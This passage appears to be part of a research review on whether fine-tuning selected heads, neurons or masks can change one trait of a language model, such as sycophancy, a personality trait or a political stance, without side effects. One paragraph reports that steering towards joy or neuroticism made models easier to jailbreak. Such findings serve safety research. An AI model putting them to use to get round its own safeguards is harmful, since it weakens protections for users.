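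In this experiment, training fewer heads made the intended change depend more on the training format and did more damage outside that format. Mytsyk and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original claim about ability, since they didn't run general benchmarks. They attribute the poor transfer to training only 32 heads on one kind of instruction.

The learning rate could also explain the result. The update to the selected heads used a rate of 0.0001, while the update to all heads used 0.00005. The two updates also covered different parts of each head. Each method had only one training run and 100 test questions. If 32 random heads showed the same weakness at the same learning rate, the cause would be the small number of heads or the training settings, not the selection.

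### What selection adds to a small update

The best argument for selecting heads is that it makes a small update more effective at changing the target trait, which is useful to a developer who can train only a few heads. In Llama-2-13B, tuning selected heads worked better than tuning the same number of random ones, and applying LoRA to selected heads worked better than applying it throughout the model.

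There is much less reason to believe that selecting heads or neurons isolates sycophancy. Ordinary LoRA protected Llama's abilities without any selection, and tuning random heads preserved its first-answer accuracy at least as well as tuning selected ones. The protection probably comes from limiting or slowing the change, or from leaving the feed-forward layers frozen. When tuning the selected heads made the model keep more of its correct answers, it also made the model keep more of its wrong ones, and tuning random heads had the same effect.

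The way these methods choose weights makes this less surprising. Path patching and probes rank components by their connection to sycophancy, but they don't measure what else those components do. When Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, their models also became less likely to accept good corrections. Lin and colleagues took ordinary text into account as well as the new examples when choosing memory slots, which suggests a better rule. A similar rule for sycophancy would favour heads that respond to unsupported objections but not to real evidence, if such heads exist.

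Testing such a rule would require training the selected heads in one copy of the model and random sets of heads in many others, until all the copies kept the same share of correct answers. Researchers could then compare the copies on mathematics, opinion questions, new instructions and corrections backed by evidence. If training the selected heads caused less unwanted change than training nearly all of the random sets, the choice of heads, and not just their small number, would be protecting the model.

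## Whether ordinary personality traits and values can be separated in the weights

Most of the evidence so far concerns sycophancy or training on harmful answers. It may not apply to a developer who wants a more outgoing assistant, because ordinary training data doesn't push a model toward a villainous persona. But the change could still spill over, because a parameter mask can confine it to one trait only if that trait uses weights that other traits don't. If extraversion and agreeableness depend on the same weights, training a model to be more extraverted may also change how agreeable it is.

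### Locating, controlling and confining a trait

Research on this subject often conflates the claims that a trait can be located, controlled and confined. Locating a trait means finding neurons whose activity reveals it. Controlling it means changing those neurons to strengthen or weaken it. Confining it means training only the weights attached to those neurons, without changing the model's other traits.

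Finding neurons that track a trait doesn't guarantee that changing them will change the trait, or that other traits will stay the same. For example, a neuron that responds to exclamation marks might help identify extraverted writing, but changing it might not make the model more outgoing. Changing another neuron might make the model both more outgoing and more agreeable.

Evidence of confinement therefore requires training under a mask and then measuring the traits that weren't supposed to change. These experiments also need random masks for comparison, as sycophancy experiments do. Most studies of ordinary personality traits don't train under a mask.

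### Personality subnetworks

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim that a model already contains a separate set of weights for each persona. Many of their tests use the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or choices: introversion or extraversion, intuition or sensing, feeling or thinking, and perceiving or judging. The MBTI isn't a validated psychological test, as they acknowledge, but it gives them sixteen clearly defined targets.

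For each persona, they ran the original model on a small set of texts that fit the persona and gave every weight a score:

score = |weight| × average size of the activation it multiplies

Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights that feed one output. The method keeps the K highest-scoring weights in each row and sets the rest to zero. The main MBTI experiments removed 60% of the weights this way.

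Suppose a row contains the weights 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and K is 2. If the average activations on introverted text are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, the scores are 0.90, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.10, so the introvert mask keeps the first two weights. If the activations on extraverted text are 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, the second score falls to 0.40 and the third rises to 0.48, so the extravert mask keeps the first and third. Both masks keep the largest weight because its size counts equally in every persona's score.

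The same happened in Llama-2-13B, where the masks for introversion and extraversion differed by only 1.34%, and those for intuition and sensing by 0.75%. If these figures are shares of all the weights, and each mask keeps 40%, then the introversion and extraversion masks share about 97% of the weights that either one keeps. The "subnetworks" in each pair are nearly the same network, rather than separate modules for each personality.

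The masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking overlap much less. Ye and colleagues report that 40% of the weights found in either mask are in both, even though they chose the pair because the personas are related. It is strange that related personas share much less than opposite ones. This may be because the score is affected by anything that changes activations, including the subject and wording of the sample texts. If so, the masks could differ for reasons other than personality.

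A contrastive version of the method favours weights whose inputs differ most between two opposing personas. It assigns each weight to at most one persona, so the masks for power-seeking and power-rejecting can't overlap. Their lack of overlap is therefore not evidence that the model itself separates the two.

### Effects on other traits and on ability

The pruned models shifted towards their targets, and with the better of two pruning methods, the switch to a target type succeeded 75% of the time. Each mask targets all four MBTI letters at once, which makes it hard to see whether changing one trait also changes the others. However, some pairs of targets differ in only one letter. If the traits were separate, switching that letter should not change the scores on the other three axes. The table gives the difference between the two scores on each axis, so a positive number means the first trait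 is stronger.

| Axis | Original model | Target ENFJ | Target ESFJ | Target INTP | Target INTJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion − extraversion | −2 | −3 | −4 | +5 | +3 |
| Intuition − sensing | +4 | +1 | −6 | +7 | +3 |
| Feeling − thinking | +1 | +9 | +2 | −7 | −7 |
| Perceiving − judging | −3 | −4 | −6 | +2 | −12 |

ENFJ and ESFJ differ only in intuition versus sensing, but the margin of feeling over thinking fell from 9 points for ENFJ to 2 for ESFJ. Changing INTP to INTJ should have affected only the judging-perceiving result, but it also lowered the margin of intuition over sensing by 4 points. The questionnaire is short, so some of these differences may be noise.

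Ye and colleagues got a similar result when they combined weights from the introversion and thinking masks. They concluded that the model moved specifically towards those two traits. The thinking score rose from 8 to 10, but the sensing score, which they hadn't targeted, also rose two points, from 5 to 7.

They also looked for the parts of the model responsible for each trait. They applied the INFP mask to Llama-3-8B and then restored the original weights of one matrix at a time. For most attention matrices, this changed little. Restoring one feed-forward matrix in an early layer reversed the perceiving–judging result, from 15–4 to 6–13, and moved the other three axes by between three and six points. Because this matrix affects all four axes, training it to change one would probably change the others too, although a finer selection of weights within the matrix might do better.

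Pruning did little measurable harm to ability. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 37.8% to 36.2% with the more damaging of the two methods, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 67.5% to 65.3%. The paper reports a loss of no more than 1.6%, which fits the first result but not the second. The small drop on MMLU is also less reassuring because the original model scored only about 13 points above random guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

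### Pruning and training under a mask

Even a perfect personality subnetwork wouldn't show that masked training confines a trait, because a pruning mask and a training mask do different things. If M is a grid of ones and zeros, W₀ the original matrix and ΔW the change from training, then

pruned matrix = M × W₀

matrix after masked training = W₀ + M × ΔW

where each entry multiplies the matching entry. In pruning, a zero deletes a weight. In masked training, a zero leaves the weight exactly as it was. Pruning can therefore change a persona by removing whatever competes with it, without altering any of the weights that remain.

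A mask that works for pruning may also be a poor choice for training. It has to keep the weights that the model needs for grammar, facts and reasoning, or the pruned model couldn't answer. Training those weights could change much of the model's general ability. A training mask should select weights that matter for the target trait and little else. The small set of weights kept by only one of two opposing masks might be a better place to start, but this is a guess, because Ye and colleagues didn't train any masked weights.

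The paper compares pruning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which was more effective. On two-choice questions about seeking power, the best pruned version of Llama-2-13B scored 56.5% and the fine-tuned model scored 64.0%. On those about seeking wealth, they scored 66.0% and 71.0%, respectively. The paper doesn't report which weights the fine-tuning changed or how it affected the model's other traits.

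### Neurons that influence writing

An earlier study gives better evidence of control. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, worked with the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions about everyday situations first as, say, an extravert and then as an introvert. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they compared how often it was active in the two sets of answers:

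difference = share of tokens active as extravert − share of tokens active as introvert

A neuron active on 60% of tokens in extraverted answers and 45% in introverted ones would have a difference of 15 percentage points. They selected every neuron with a difference of more than 10 points in either direction, about 20,000 per trait. To make the model extraverted, they raised the activity of the extravert neurons and deactivated the introvert neurons while it wrote.

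The neuron method worked about as well as training a rank-8 LoRA update. A judge model scored answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the requested side of a trait, and the researchers added the scores for the two opposite sides. The neuron method averaged 9.43 out of 10 across the five traits, compared with 9.61 for LoRA. Human raters ranked the neuron method slightly higher on average. The researchers did not compare it with full fine-tuning.

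So these neurons influence what the model writes, at least when an experimenter changes about 20,000 of them together. But the main results don't include scores for the traits that were meant to stay the same. A model with its extravert neurons turned up might also have become more agreeable or less careful, and an extraversion score wouldn't show either change. The intervention also changes activations and leaves every weight alone, so it doesn't show that training only some of the weights would confine a change to one trait.

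The same is true of *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes editing a model's activations while it generates text. In one example, the edit makes the answer agreeable or neurotic despite a prompt for an extraverted one.

### Neurons that recognise a trait

Neurons that recognise a trait may have much less influence on the model's output. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave models the 60 statements of a standard Big Five questionnaire and asked which trait each was about. They then looked for neurons most active on the statements for one trait.

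The sets of neurons for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would, but this is limited support for masking because the selection method makes a low overlap likely. The method ranks the 60 statements by how active a neuron is on each one. It then scores the neuron by average precision, which is high when the statements for the chosen trait rank near the top. Each trait has 12 statements. If all 12 extraversion statements rank first, the neuron gets a perfect score of 1 for extraversion but at most 0.33 for agreeableness, because no agreeableness statement can rank higher than thirteenth. A neuron that responds equally to both traits would score badly for both. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that they didn't search for neurons that respond to several traits.

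To test control, they forced the neurons for one trait to be very active and those for another very inactive. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for some traits, this switched a linear probe's label for the model's activations to the intended one more than 80% of the time, with little movement towards other labels.

The effect on the model's own answers was much weaker. Even when the researchers changed the top 30% of neurons for each trait, the answer switched to the intended trait at most about half the time. Extraversion was the easiest to produce. When they aimed for agreeableness or neuroticism, the model often answered "extraversion" instead, perhaps because the extraversion neurons overlapped most with the others. Changing the neurons in only one layer had almost no effect on the answers, although the same kind of change had easily shifted the probe's output.

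A developer who checked only the probe would think the edit had worked cleanly, but the model's answers had changed less, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Low overlap between sets of neurons didn't prevent spillover either.

Deng and colleagues found that neurons that were active while the model was acting out a trait had a strong effect on its writing. Harada and Hamada instead asked the model to name the trait in a given sentence, which tests its knowledge of personality rather than its own personality. Their result therefore doesn't show that trait neurons in general barely affect writing. For training under a personality mask, neurons chosen for their activity during writing are probably the better candidates.

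### Side effects that come from the trait itself

Some spillover may come from the trait itself rather than from shared weights. When Deng and colleagues turned up the neurons for neuroticism, the model's performance on tests of general ability fell more than with any other trait. They read its answers and found that it had become anxious and unsure of its explanations, which led to wrong answers. When they turned up conscientiousness, the model explained its reasoning in detail and did better on every test.

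*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 100,000 dialogues to train models towards high or low levels of each Big Five trait. Models trained to be more conscientious, more agreeable, less extraverted or less neurotic did better on reasoning tasks. The results for conscientiousness and neuroticism agree with those from the neuron method, even though that method changes no weights. This makes it more likely that the trait itself was responsible.

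Li and colleagues also report that training produced correlations between traits that were closer to human data than prompting did. This suited their goal of creating realistic personalities. But human traits are correlated, so a model that imitates people well will tend to change several traits together. A developer who wants to change only one trait may have to accept a less realistic personality.

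Prompts provide the best evidence that spillover doesn't require any change in the weights. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, used prompts, vectors added to the activations, and LoRA training to give models emotions and Big Five traits, then tested safety, fairness and truthfulness. Adding a vector for joy to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made it easier to jailbreak, and a prompt that asked for joy also weakened its safety. A prompt that asked for more openness improved its awareness of privacy. Prompts leave every weight frozen, so no mask could have prevented their side effects.

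Other side effects did seem to depend on the method. Training a model with LoRA to be more neurotic made it easier to jailbreak, and adding a vector for agreeableness made it more likely to agree with stereotypes. A mask might reduce these side effects, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning or any mask, so it isn't clear whether training fewer weights would have helped.

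They also found that their LoRA-trained models changed a lot on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, but much less in their answers to realistic situations and in their writing style. If extraversion were the target trait and a masked model scored higher on it but the same on the other four traits, the change would look confined. But the model might only have learned to choose different answers on the questionnaire, and its behaviour might have changed little.

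### Political training that spreads across topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a real test of confinement in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four open models with three to eight billion weights on right-leaning answers about one of six topics at a time (crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science). Training on any one topic changed the models' views on the others.

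The researchers scored each answer as −1 if a judge model called it left-leaning and +1 if right-leaning, then averaged the scores for each topic. Their measure of spillover is the typical shift on the five topics that weren't in the training data:

spillover = √[average of (stance after training − stance before)²]

If two untrained topics moved by 0.3 and 0.5, the spillover would be √[(0.09 + 0.25)/2], or about 0.41. The stance scale runs from −1 to +1, so the largest possible shift is 2.

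To find out where the spillover came from, Zhang and colleagues trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on each topic, then selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between the two. About 4.35% of all neurons were selected for all six topics, and they call these general political neurons. Only about 0.65% were specific to a topic. Most of the neurons selected for one topic were therefore selected for every topic, which is what we would expect if political views largely share the same weights. Some of these neurons may not be political, because a neuron that reacts strongly to any kind of fine-tuning would also be selected for all six topics.

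Researchers copied neuron activity from a right-leaning model into the original one to test whether those neurons control its answers. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the topic in question, with small shifts elsewhere.

To confine the change, they then trained the models again with the general political neurons frozen and, as a control, with randomly chosen neurons frozen. The table shows the models' spillover scores, averaged over the six training topics.

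| Model | Nothing frozen | Random neurons frozen | General political neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced spillover in all four models, but freezing random neurons did not. According to the paper, the trained topic still moved about as far as before, so the reduction doesn't seem to come from the models learning less. This is better evidence that careful selection helps than the sycophancy experiments, in which tuning random heads had much the same side effects as tuning selected ones.

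The spillover fell by between 33% and 40% of its original level, so about two thirds of it remained. The paper describes the reduction as about 20%, which in three of the four models matches the absolute fall in the score, such as the drop of 0.21 from 0.63 to 0.42.

The results also varied by topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the neurons halved the spillover from training on crime (from 0.85 to 0.43) but barely changed the spillover from training on science (from 0.55 to 0.51).

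Zhang and colleagues measured spillover only on other political topics and scored the quality of answers only for grammar and relevance. A model could have become less honest or less willing to accept correction without affecting any of these measurements. The test prompts also asked the model to write from a "leaning perspective", so the tests measured which side it took when told to take one, not how often it would bring politics into an ordinary conversation.

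It is also unclear whether the unfrozen runs were full fine-tuning. The paper gives the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, but doesn't mention LoRA or say that every weight was trainable. The researchers used a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, too little for ordinary full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-weight model, so they must have reduced memory use somehow.

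This method is nearly the opposite of pinpoint tuning, because Zhang and colleagues froze a few neurons that affect many political topics and left the others trainable. Their paper at one point describes training only the topic-specific neurons, but the procedure also trains every neuron they hadn't classified as political. Nobody has tested whether training the topic-specific 0.65% alone would confine the change better or fail to teach the new stance.

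When the researchers froze more neurons, widening the selection from the top 5% for each topic to the top 25%, average spillover in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.42 to 0.58, close to the 0.63 they saw with nothing frozen. They think the wider selection was worse at separating general neurons from topic-specific ones. But it included every neuron in the smaller set, so the general neurons frozen before were still frozen. More likely, the wider selection also froze neurons that the model could have used to learn the new stance on one topic, so training changed other weights that affected more of its views.
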